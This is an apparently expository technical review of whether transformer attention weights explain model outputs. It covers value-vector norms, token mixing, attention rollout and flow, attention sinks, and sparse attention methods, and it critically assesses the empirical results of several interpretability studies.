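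Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer with equal attention weights can solve the task for sequences of any length. In experiments, models with equal weights were more than 99% accurate. One way to do it is to give matching brackets value vectors that cancel out. For "[()", the simplified contributions are:

| Bracket | Square bracket, first level | Round bracket, second level |
|---|---|---|
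| [ | +1 | 0 |
| ( | 0 | +1 |
| ) | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | +1 | 0 |

The sum shows that a square bracket is still open, and the following feed-forward network can use it to predict "]". This mechanism is easy to explain from the value vectors, although its attention has the highest possible entropy and its heat map shows no pattern.

A neat attention pattern can also be irrelevant. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Some heads attended only to closing brackets, and others only to one bracket type. These patterns don't explain how the model copies a sequence, though a person might take them for parts of an algorithm. The residual stream already carries each token forward, so the model can copy it without using attention.

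These are tiny models of an artificial language, and each attention map could still accurately describe its own model. Also, on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, models in which matching brackets came closer to canceling out tended to be more accurate. Differences in attention that had no visible effect on short sequences could therefore reflect real differences in how the models worked.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, extended the comparison to larger models trained on ordinary text. They trained 26 versions of a GPT-style transformer, with 2 to 12 layers, from different random seeds, running most versions 50 times and the 12-layer ones five times. Matching heads by their position in each model would be misleading, because the same kind of head can appear in different places. For example, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic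 Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token emerged in *Pythia* models after about 1,000 training steps in every run, but in the smallest model they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

Bali and colleagues therefore matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of the other model. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two tables of attention weights, which is 1 if the tables are identical. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the last layer. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

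A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads' attention overlaps. Choosing the best match raises the score, and with causal masking the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads have that weight in common. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream varied less between runs than the attention heads. They used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so it's uncertain how large the difference is, but the result fits the idea that different attention patterns can produce similar internal information.

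Adding weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters from growing too large, made the attention heads of the deeper models considerably more similar across runs, while the models predicted text about as well as before. Anyone who audits a model by its attention maps should therefore expect to repeat the work after retraining, even if the new model performs just as well.

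## From attention weights to token contributions in a transformer

Even if a transformer's attention weights were unique and stable across training runs, they wouldn't measure how much each input token contributes to the output. A weight multiplies a value vector, which may be long or short. In later layers, that vector holds information from many tokens. Some information also reaches the output without passing through attention.

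### Weight times vector length

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two positions whose value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. Their contributions to the head's output have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the position with weight 0.1 contributes more than five times as much as the other. The attention entropy is 0.33 nats, and it would be the same if the two value vectors swapped lengths.

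Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, based a method of analysis on this point. They wrote the output of a head at position *i* as

$$y_i=\sum_{j}a_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where *a_ij* is the attention weight and *f*(*x_j*) is the value vector at position *j* multiplied by the head's output matrix. They then measured the length of each term, ‖*a_ij* *f*(*x_j*)‖, instead of the weight alone.

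In BERT, the lengths of these vectors typically varied by about 22% around their mean, but in one head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The weights were most misleading for the marker that separates two passages. Earlier work had found that BERT puts a lot of weight on this marker, but that changing this weight hardly affects the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be shorter when its weights were larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so its contribution stayed small. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for other tokens.

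Common words also had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT mostly because their vectors are shorter, which a heat map of attention weights doesn't show.

The researchers also extracted word alignments from a German-to-English transformer by linking each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, using contributions instead of weights lowered the alignment error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%, compared with 28.4% for the conventional alignment program fast_align. The transformer results depend on pairing the attention at each step with the English word the decoder has just read. When the researchers paired it with the word the decoder was about to produce, the best error rates were 47.7%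 for weights and 41.4% for contributions.

However, length doesn't measure direction. If two positions contribute (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), each contribution has a length of 0.5, but they cancel out and the head's output is zero. A long contribution may also have little effect on later layers. The method corrects how we read one attention step, but it doesn't show how that step affects the final output.

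### How layers mix tokens

Each attention step adds information from other tokens to the vector at a position. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. For each position *j* and layer, they computed how strongly the vector there, *e_j*, responds to a small change in each input token *x_i*, as a share of the total:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\lVert\partial e_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial e_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

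| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The texts averaged 58 tokens, so if all tokens contributed equally, each would contribute less than 2%. A position's own token is usually still the largest contributor, and nearby words contribute more than distant ones. But in the last layer, nearly 90% of a typical vector's sensitivity is to other tokens. A weight of 0.95 on "wonderful" in a late layer therefore applies to a vector that mixes "wonderful" with other tokens.

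Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input vectors, and it identified the right token in the text 93% of the time. Most vectors can therefore still be matched to the tokens they started from, so the labels on a heat map are not arbitrary. But a head that attends to the vector for "wonderful" isn't necessarily using information about that word. The shares are also based on gradients, so they measure sensitivity rather than amounts of information.

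### Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens, both using only the attention weights.

A simplified version of the biased film-review classifier shows how they work. It has two layers and three tokens, "Reed", "wonderful" and a full stop, and it makes its prediction from the vector at the full stop. In layer 1, "wonderful" puts 0.8 of its weight on "Reed" and 0.2 on itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the full stop puts 0.9 on "wonderful" and 0.1 on "Reed". (These numbers round the tiny weights that softmax would produce down to zero.)

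1. **Average the heads.** Each layer then has a single table of weights, *W*. The numbers above are already averages.
2. **Add the residual connection.** Each position keeps its old vector and adds the result of attention to it. Abnar and Zuidema represent this as *A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix. This halves every weight and gives each position an extra 0.5 on itself. In layer 1, "wonderful" now has 0.4 on "Reed" and 0.6 on itself. In layer 2, the full stop has 0.05 on "Reed", 0.45 on "wonderful" and 0.5 on itself.
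3. **Combine the paths.** Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths. From the full stop to "Reed", the path through "Reed" gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the path through "wonderful" gives 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, for a total of 0.23. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The same two paths carry 0.05 and 0.40, for a total of 0.45.

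With more layers, rollout multiplies more tables together. Flow needs a maximum-flow algorithm, because several paths can then share a pipe.

| Score for | Reed | wonderful | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Attention flow | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Flow scores each token separately, so its scores need not sum to 1. In layer 2, "wonderful" has nine times the attention weight of "Reed", but both methods give the two tokens about the same score. The layer 2 weights have an entropy of 0.33 nats, while the rollout scores have an entropy of 1.04 nats, or 2.8 effective tokens. Attention in the last layer can therefore be focused even when the output depends on most of the input.

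Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced one token at a time with a placeholder and measured the effect on the probability of the right answer. The table shows the average rank correlations between these effects and the attention scores.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
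|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention did well in the first layer, where each vector still represents a single token, and poorly in the later layers, as expected if mixing is the main problem. In the last layer, rollout and flow agreed with gradients better than raw attention did (0.54 and 0.61, against 0.46).

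The advantage almost disappeared in DistilBERT. For 100 film-review sentences, the last layer's correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema stress that their methods make many simplifying assumptions. Both ignore the lengths of the value vectors and the effects of feed-forward layers, and averaging the heads can hide an important one. In models with causal masking, more positions can attend to early tokens, which biases both methods toward them. Flow is also slow, since doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 16.

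### How attention sinks arise

Value vectors and mixing matter most at attention sinks, the positions that receive a lot of weight from many queries regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads in Llama 3.1 that put an average of at least 80% of their weight on the first token. It was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model.

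*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how sinks form in Llama and Qwen models. Because of causal masking, the first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform its vector the same way in every text. This turns the vector toward a direction that an early feed-forward layer strongly amplifies, which gives a few of its entries extreme values. In the seven models tested, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary triggered this effect when placed first, but rarely did elsewhere. Periods and line breaks can also trigger it beyond the first position, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

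The residual stream carries the extreme values through the middle layers. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. In vectors with extreme values, this shrinks the other entries to almost nothing. The rescaled vector, and therefore its key, is nearly the same whatever the token was. Many heads learn queries that match this key by default.

Extreme values are not essential to attention sinks, however. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra rescaling step, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sinks hardly changed (from 46.0% to 44.7%). *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism produces sinks in all models, because other models with sinks lack at least one of the components that produce them in GPT-2.

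### What a head does when it rests on a sink

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. The most common explanation of attention sinks is that they absorb weight with little effect on the output when the head has nothing useful to add.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that an attention sink is unavoidable for one simple task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If it put substantial weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and the model couldn't recover their average at the trigger. An accurate one-layer model must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at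 some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task without a sink, using attention weights that don't have to sum to 1.

Some real heads work much like this. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. Barbero and colleagues found that, for this head, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 that is active on computer code but dormant on Wikipedia text, where its weight concentrates on the first token. Such a head has its lowest entropy on the texts where it contributes least. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that removing a dormant head's output left the model's loss unchanged.

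For example, a head might put 0.99 of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.05, and spread the other 0.01 evenly over 99 tokens whose value vectors have length 5. The entropy would be only 0.10 nats, or 1.1 effective positions, but the head's output would have a length of at most 0.1. If the 0.99 were on one of those tokens instead of the sink, the entropy would be the same, but the output would be about 50 times as long.

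*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses near-zero entropy to detect sinks, including ones that move away from the first token. This is the opposite of reading low entropy as a sign that a head's attention explains the output. Average entropy is ambiguous too. In OPT-1.3B, it falls from 3.91 nats in the first layer to 0.79 in the 23rd. Dangal and Shakya (2026) interpret this as gradual refinement in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, but more heads attending mostly to a sink in later layers could produce the same decline.

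Leaving the first token out of the calculation doesn't always solve the problem. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks at language tags and punctuation marks in NLLB-200, and recommends filtering them out before extracting alignments or drawing heat maps. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps, the sink can change position between steps.

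Sinks can still be important to a model. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the other positions' vectors when the start marker was missing. They argue that sinks prevent deep models from mixing tokens so much that the tokens' vectors become too similar. When they trained small models with the marker always in first position and then removed it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A leave-one-out test would therefore give the marker a very high importance score, as its attention weight does, even though the marker contains no information about the text.

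Nor are all sinks empty. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, showed that some of them broadcast information, adding much the same vector to many positions. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on a sink and its output has a length of at most δ, the sink's value vector *v_s* must satisfy

$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}$$

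where *V* is the length of the longest value vector. With a weight of 0.95, an output of at most 0.1 and value vectors of up to 5, the sink's vector can't be longer than 0.37. A sink with a vector of ordinary length must therefore be passing something on.

Both types occur in the vision transformer DINOv2. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers had vectors of normal length. Setting the short vectors to zero barely changed the model's final representation of the image, but removing the contribution of the broadcasting sinks changed it more. The attention weights of the two types look alike, so a reader cannot distinguish them using a heat map or its entropy.

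Most of the evidence from language models favors the explanation that sinks let heads do nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists BERT, Llama and OLMo among the models in which sinks have short value vectors, though it's still unclear how training shortens them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing the heads with the strongest first-token sinks consistently had little effect. When Sun and colleagues gave each head a gate that could shut off its output depending on the input, the sinks disappeared and the model predicted text about as well as before.

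### Residual connections and feed-forward layers

When a head attends mostly to an empty sink, the residual connection carries the position's existing vector forward nearly unchanged. The attention weights don't show this carried-forward information, which was enough to solve the whole task in the copying model of Wen and colleagues. Rollout and flow include the residual connection, but always give it half the total weight. If a position's vector has length 20 and a layer's heads together add a vector of length 1, the ratio of the residual contribution to the attention contribution is closer to 20 to 1.

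Feed-forward layers also change the vector at each position without affecting the attention weights in the same layer. For example, in the earlier classifier where "not" reverses the next word's score, a feed-forward layer could do the reversing.

The extreme values behind many sinks are a measured example of such an effect. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that one early feed-forward layer acts on a few entries roughly like a squaring function, so doubling a vector's component in the critical direction roughly quadruples the result. Most tokens have almost no component in that direction and pass through without a spike.

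### An experiment that redirected attention

If attention weights measure how much each token contributes to a model's output, moving attention toward useful tokens should improve that output. Dangal and Shakya tested this with articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens. They hypothesized that these tokens act as relays that help a model retain context over the length of a clause. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers of four language models.

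The largest constant raised the average attention weight on function tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). The predicted benefit mostly failed to appear:

- GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement at any distance.
- The 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse, by up to 5 percentage points, but this result comes from only two runs.
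- OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90, which Dangal and Shakya count as a net effect of about zero.

They conclude that average attention describes a model's computation but doesn't determine how well the model works. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. They confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, and they acknowledge that sinks could have absorbed the change at the longer distances where they looked for a benefit. The increase was also small in absolute terms, at less than 0.3% of a query's total attention per token. They define the attention change much more precisely than the measure behind the reported performance percentages.

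A second experiment tested whether models whose attention falls off faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. The model had to rank the right name above three distractors. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. By Dangal and Shakya's own measurements, OPT's attention falls off more slowly, so its better retrieval is what one would expect if attention mattered, though they present it as the opposite. Better evidence for their view is that both models retrieved facts more accurately as the distance grew, while their average attention fell. This evidence is weakened because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

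Adding new function tokens had more effect than redirecting attention to existing ones. With the target 80 tokens away, inserting commas between content words lowered GPT-2's probability for the right word by 0.007, while inserting random words lowered it by 0.029. In the larger Llama model, the commas moved the right word up thousands of places in the ranking. Dangal and Shakya argue that a new comma creates a new position, whose vector every layer then helps to compute, whereas the added constant only increases access to existing vectors. However, they inserted the random words at random places, so part of the difference may come from where the commas went.

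## Whether sparser attention makes a model easier to understand

Most of the experiments so far examined models with ordinary softmax attention. If focused attention makes a model interpretable, training a model to attend to fewer positions should make it easier to understand. Several teams have tried this, and their results depend on which part of the model they made sparse and what they wanted to understand.

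### Attention weights of exactly zero

In sparse attention, most weights are exactly zero. Softmax can't produce zeros, so sparse attention needs a different function. Martins and Astudillo introduced one called sparsemax in 2016. It takes the scores *z* and finds the closest set of weights *p* that are nonnegative and sum to 1:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\lVert p-z\rVert^2$$

This means subtracting the same number from every score and replacing negative results with zero. The number subtracted is whatever makes the resulting weights sum to 1. For scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, that number is 0.3, so the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

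Sparsemax has no setting for how sparse the result should be. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018) added one in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*. In the simplest form of their function, sparsegen, the model divides the scores by 1 − λ, where λ can be any number below 1, and then applies sparsemax. The table shows the results for the same three scores.

| Function | Attention weights | Nonzero weights | Entropy (nats) |
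|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.48, 0.32, 0.20 | 3 | 1.04 |
| Sparsegen, λ = −1 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 3 | 0.93 |
| Sparsemax (λ = 0) | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.75 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

A larger λ therefore makes attention sparser. One sentence in the 2018 paper reverses the limits, giving equal weights as λ approaches 1, but the formula and the rest of the paper match the table. The direction matters for interpreting a later experiment.

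Sparsity and low entropy are related but different. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 nearly halves the entropy without adding any zero weights. Conversely, a head that divides its attention equally among 50 of 1,000 positions has 95% of its weights at zero, but its entropy is 3.9 nats. Unlike a small weight, a zero weight also guarantees that the head takes no information from that position.

### Skewed weights and informative vectors

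Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, provide some of the most direct support for the idea that uneven attention weights explain more. They tested whether attention gives the most weight to the vectors that have the highest mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

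They collected the vector with the largest weight from every text in a dataset and estimated how much these vectors revealed about the model's outputs. They repeated this for the vectors with the second-largest weight, the third-largest and so on. Finally, they compared the ranking by weight with the ranking by how much the vectors revealed, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to the top ranks.

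Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang combined three encoders with three kinds of attention and trained each combination on 11 datasets, for 99 settings in all. The average τ was 0.80 for the additive attention of Bahdanau and colleagues and 0.45 for a version of the dot-product attention that transformers use. Models with a low τ tended to have more even weights. To test whether the even weights caused the low τ, they replaced softmax with Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 0.8, which tends to make the weights more skewed. τ rose or stayed the same in 85 of the 99 settings, including 59 of the 63 for classification but only 6 of the 9 for natural language inference. They conclude that skewed attention is a better choice for explainable models.

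The count of 85 includes the unchanged cases, which were reportedly already close to a τ of 1, and it doesn't show how large the improvements were. Gumbel-Softmax also adds random noise to the scores, so the experiment changed more than the skew. The method pools vectors from many texts, so it shows that the top-ranked vectors are the most informative on average, but they may not be the most informative in a particular text.

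The larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the vectors are internal, so a vector at "wonderful" can be informative because it contains information about another word. They also trained adversarial models, like those of Wiegreffe and Pinter, to have different attention from the original model. The correlation with mutual information fell by at most 0.09, which they read as a sign that attention is robust. But if two quite different sets of weights both pick out informative vectors, much of the same information is probably available at several positions, and neither set shows which words the information came from.

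### Sparse attention in text classifiers

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether attention to internal vectors can be read as attention to the corresponding input words. They trained a recurrent network and a small transformer with two layers and one head on three of Jain and Wallace's classification tasks.

They first measured how many input tokens influence each internal vector. For each vector, they computed the gradient of its length with respect to every input token, rescaled these gradients to sum to 1, and calculated their normalized entropy, which is high when many tokens have a similar influence.

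| Model | Long film reviews | Posts about hockey or baseball | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

For a film review of average length (179 tokens), a value of 0.72 corresponds to about 42 equally influential tokens. Even the lowest value, 0.46, corresponds to about 9 in a post of average length. So even if sparse attention selects only three vectors, the decision may depend on dozens of words.

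They then used Kendall's τ to compare attention weights with gradient importance, once for the input tokens and once for the internal vectors.

| Model and task | Input tokens, softmax | Input tokens, sparsemax | Internal vectors, softmax | Internal vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, long reviews | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, posts | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, short reviews | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
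| Transformer, long reviews | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, posts | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, short reviews | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In the right half of the table, sparse attention is usually a better guide to the important internal vectors, which is consistent with Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang. This is partly automatic, because a vector with a weight of zero in the final attention step can't affect the output through that step, so its gradient is zero too. The transformer's attention was a poor guide even to its internal vectors when measured against leave-one-out scores, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.25 under sparsemax.

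The left half shows no such benefit for input tokens. Sparsemax lowered the correlation in four of six cases and raised it in two. With leave-one-out scores, it lowered the correlation in three cases and raised it in three. On the long film reviews, Meister and colleagues also varied λ in sparsegen, and the correlation with input importance tended to fall as λ rose. They conclude that inducing sparsity may make attention less suitable for explaining a model's behavior.

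Another of their results contradicts their description of it. They measured the entropy of importance over the input tokens, which is higher when importance is more spread out, and correlated it with λ. The correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.94, which they take to mean that importance becomes more spread out as attention gets sparser. But they define λ so that larger values are sparser, as Laha and colleagues' formula requires, so negative correlations mean that importance became more concentrated, which would favor sparse attention. If larger values of λ meant less sparse attention, this conclusion would be right, but the one about falling agreement would be wrong. The comparison of softmax and sparsemax doesn't involve λ, and on long reviews three of its four correlations with input importance also fell. The mistake is therefore probably in the entropy result. In either case, the entropy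 stayed high at every setting, so sparse attention never came with a short list of important words.

Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention tends to make the encoder mix words more or move information to other positions. Their measurements give little support to the first idea, because the influence on each internal vector was slightly less spread out with sparsemax in five of six cases. They have strong evidence that sparse attention weights don't imply few important words, but much weaker evidence that sparsity makes the problem worse.

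Treviso and Martins had viewed sparse attention more favorably a year earlier. They trained recurrent classifiers with softmax, sparsemax and 1.5-entmax, a function between the two, and treated every word with a nonzero weight as part of the explanation. Sparsemax changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on all five datasets. It selected about 13 words on average from long film reviews, and nobody had to set that number in advance.

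When people saw only the words selected by the sparsemax classifier, in random order, they guessed its decision on film reviews 88% of the time. They did about as well (89%) with the five words with the largest weights. For natural language inference, they were right 72% of the time with all the selected words, about eight on average, and 68% with the top four. The softmax classifier's top five words from film reviews also gave 89%, although success rates for different classifiers aren't strictly comparable. The experiment shows that sparse attention can set a reasonable length for an explanation, but not that people understand a sparse classifier better than an ordinary one.

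Treviso and Martins also argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, because unselected words get zero weight. This is true of the vectors at those words, but the words themselves can still influence the decision through other vectors, as Meister and colleagues' measurements suggest. The two studies are compatible, since a person can often guess a decision from words that don't fully account for it.

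### Removing connections throughout a language model

Draye, Lei and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse in every layer of an existing language model. They adapted a method from SPARTAN, a model by Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2025) that represents a scene as a set of objects and predicts how it will change. The method adds a gate to every pair of positions in every head. The gate is a random variable that is either 0 or 1:

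$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}\right)\qquad\qquad\text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *q_i* and *k_j* are the query and key, *a_ij* is the ordinary softmax weight and *v_j* is the value vector. If the gate is 0, nothing passes from position *j* to position *i* in that head. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. The penalty on open gates grows while the loss is below the target and shrinks when it is above.

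The resulting sparsity is different from low entropy. If softmax gives 100 positions a weight of 0.01 each and only one gate is open, the head has a single connection, even though its softmax weights have the highest possible entropy. The model doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, so a head can close all its gates and do nothing. As a result, the sparse version of GPT-2 hardly needs an attention sink. From the sixth of its twelve layers onward, it puts almost no weight on the start marker, while the ordinary version puts a lot there.

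Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss for the sparse model | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Text length in training (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both sparse models ended within 0.01 of their targets, which allow perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between) to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. These increases are small for removing over 99% of the connections, though the abstract slightly overstates the result when it says the models retain their original loss. In a preliminary test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and texts of up to 8,192 tokens, the sparse version found hidden facts about as often as an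 ordinary version with similar training (91.9% and 91.8%).

To test whether the sparse models are easier to understand, Draye and colleagues searched for circuits. They gave a model two similar prompts that call for different answers, then replaced the activity of individual heads or connections on the first prompt with their activity on the second. They ranked these components by how far the replacement moved the model toward the wrong answer. They measured the circuit's size as the number of top-ranked components needed to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

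On a task that involves copying a letter from earlier in the prompt, ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads and sparse GPT-2 needed 9. The nine heads also had cleaner patterns, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across the other tasks, such as working out which of two people receives a gift, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

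The reduction in connections is partly to be expected, because the sparse models have hundreds of times fewer connections to begin with. The number of heads is a more informative comparison, and it showed a smaller reduction. For each model, the researchers also reported whichever of two ways of disabling components gave the smallest circuits.

Draye and colleagues also examined how features of GPT-2's internal vectors influence each other. To account for 90% of the influence between two features, they needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model than in the ordinary one. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from features related to "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. A researcher can realistically examine the queries and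 keys of five heads one by one. When they did this, they found that the keys responded to features for both "opposite" and "large".

### Does the sparse model work like the original?

A smaller circuit in a sparse model helps explain the original model only if both models work in the same way. If they don't, a company that audits the sparse version but deploys the original can't rely on the audit to understand the model it deploys.

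Draye and colleagues compared the two versions of GPT-2 and found that the most important heads overlapped by about 40–50% on two tasks. They also compared the open gates of each sparse head with the same number of top attention weights in the corresponding ordinary head. These individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

These figures suggest that the training reorganized much of the computation. The figure for heads is hard to judge without comparing it to chance, because two random sets of 40 from GPT-2's 144 heads would overlap by 28% on average.

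Draye and colleagues reply that they never meant to preserve the original circuits. In their view, ordinary models often spread a computation over more components than necessary, and the training is meant to reorganize it into something simpler, so the circuits are expected to differ. This is a good answer for anyone willing to use the sparse model in place of the original, particularly since it performs nearly as well. But the simple circuits are then evidence about the sparse model, and they can't show how the original worked or confirm that its most focused heads were the important ones. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

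### Entropy that falls as a head learns

In some cases, entropy falls as a head learns a pattern that people can read. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads to take 16 random bits and produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three specific input bits are 1. The positions of those three bits differ for each output but stay fixed throughout training, so the researchers knew where the model should attend.

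The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped abruptly as the model learned to predict one more output bit. During one drop, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads fell sharply. The heads had spread their attention almost evenly before the drop, but afterward they together attended to the correct bits for one output. When Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions from the start, the model learned the task almost immediately, which suggests that finding the pattern was the hard part of learning the task.

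They saw similar changes in Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. When a model learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, some heads went from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns, such as attending to the previous token. Copying the attention weights of up to 16 such heads into the preceding checkpoint, a version of the model saved earlier in training, recovered most of the improvement, so the new patterns contributed to the ability.

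This is the best case for treating low entropy as a sign that a model is understandable, but it depends on the task. A head that attends equally to the three relevant bits has an entropy of 1.10 nats, compared with 2.77 for equal attention to all 16. A head that attended to only one of the three would have even lower entropy but show less of the solution. If an output depended on ten bits, the correct pattern would be fairly diffuse. As with "not good" and "not bad", even a perfect attention map wouldn't show how the model combines the bits.

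### Why the results differ

Meister and colleagues asked whether attention weights faithfully show which words mattered, while Draye and colleagues asked how many components a researcher has to examine to trace a mechanism. Their conclusions are nearly opposite, but a model could easily do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, a circuit of five heads may be simple to trace, but if its input vectors already mix many words, the attention weights still don't show which words were responsible.

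It also matters where attention is sparse. Treviso and Martins's classifiers had sparse weights in a single attention step, after a recurrent encoder that could already have mixed information between words. Draye and colleagues restricted the transfer of information between positions in every layer. Each internal vector should then contain information from fewer tokens, which should make attention weights a better guide to the input. Measuring how widely influence is spread across the input in Draye and colleagues' models, as Meister and colleagues did in their own, would test this directly.

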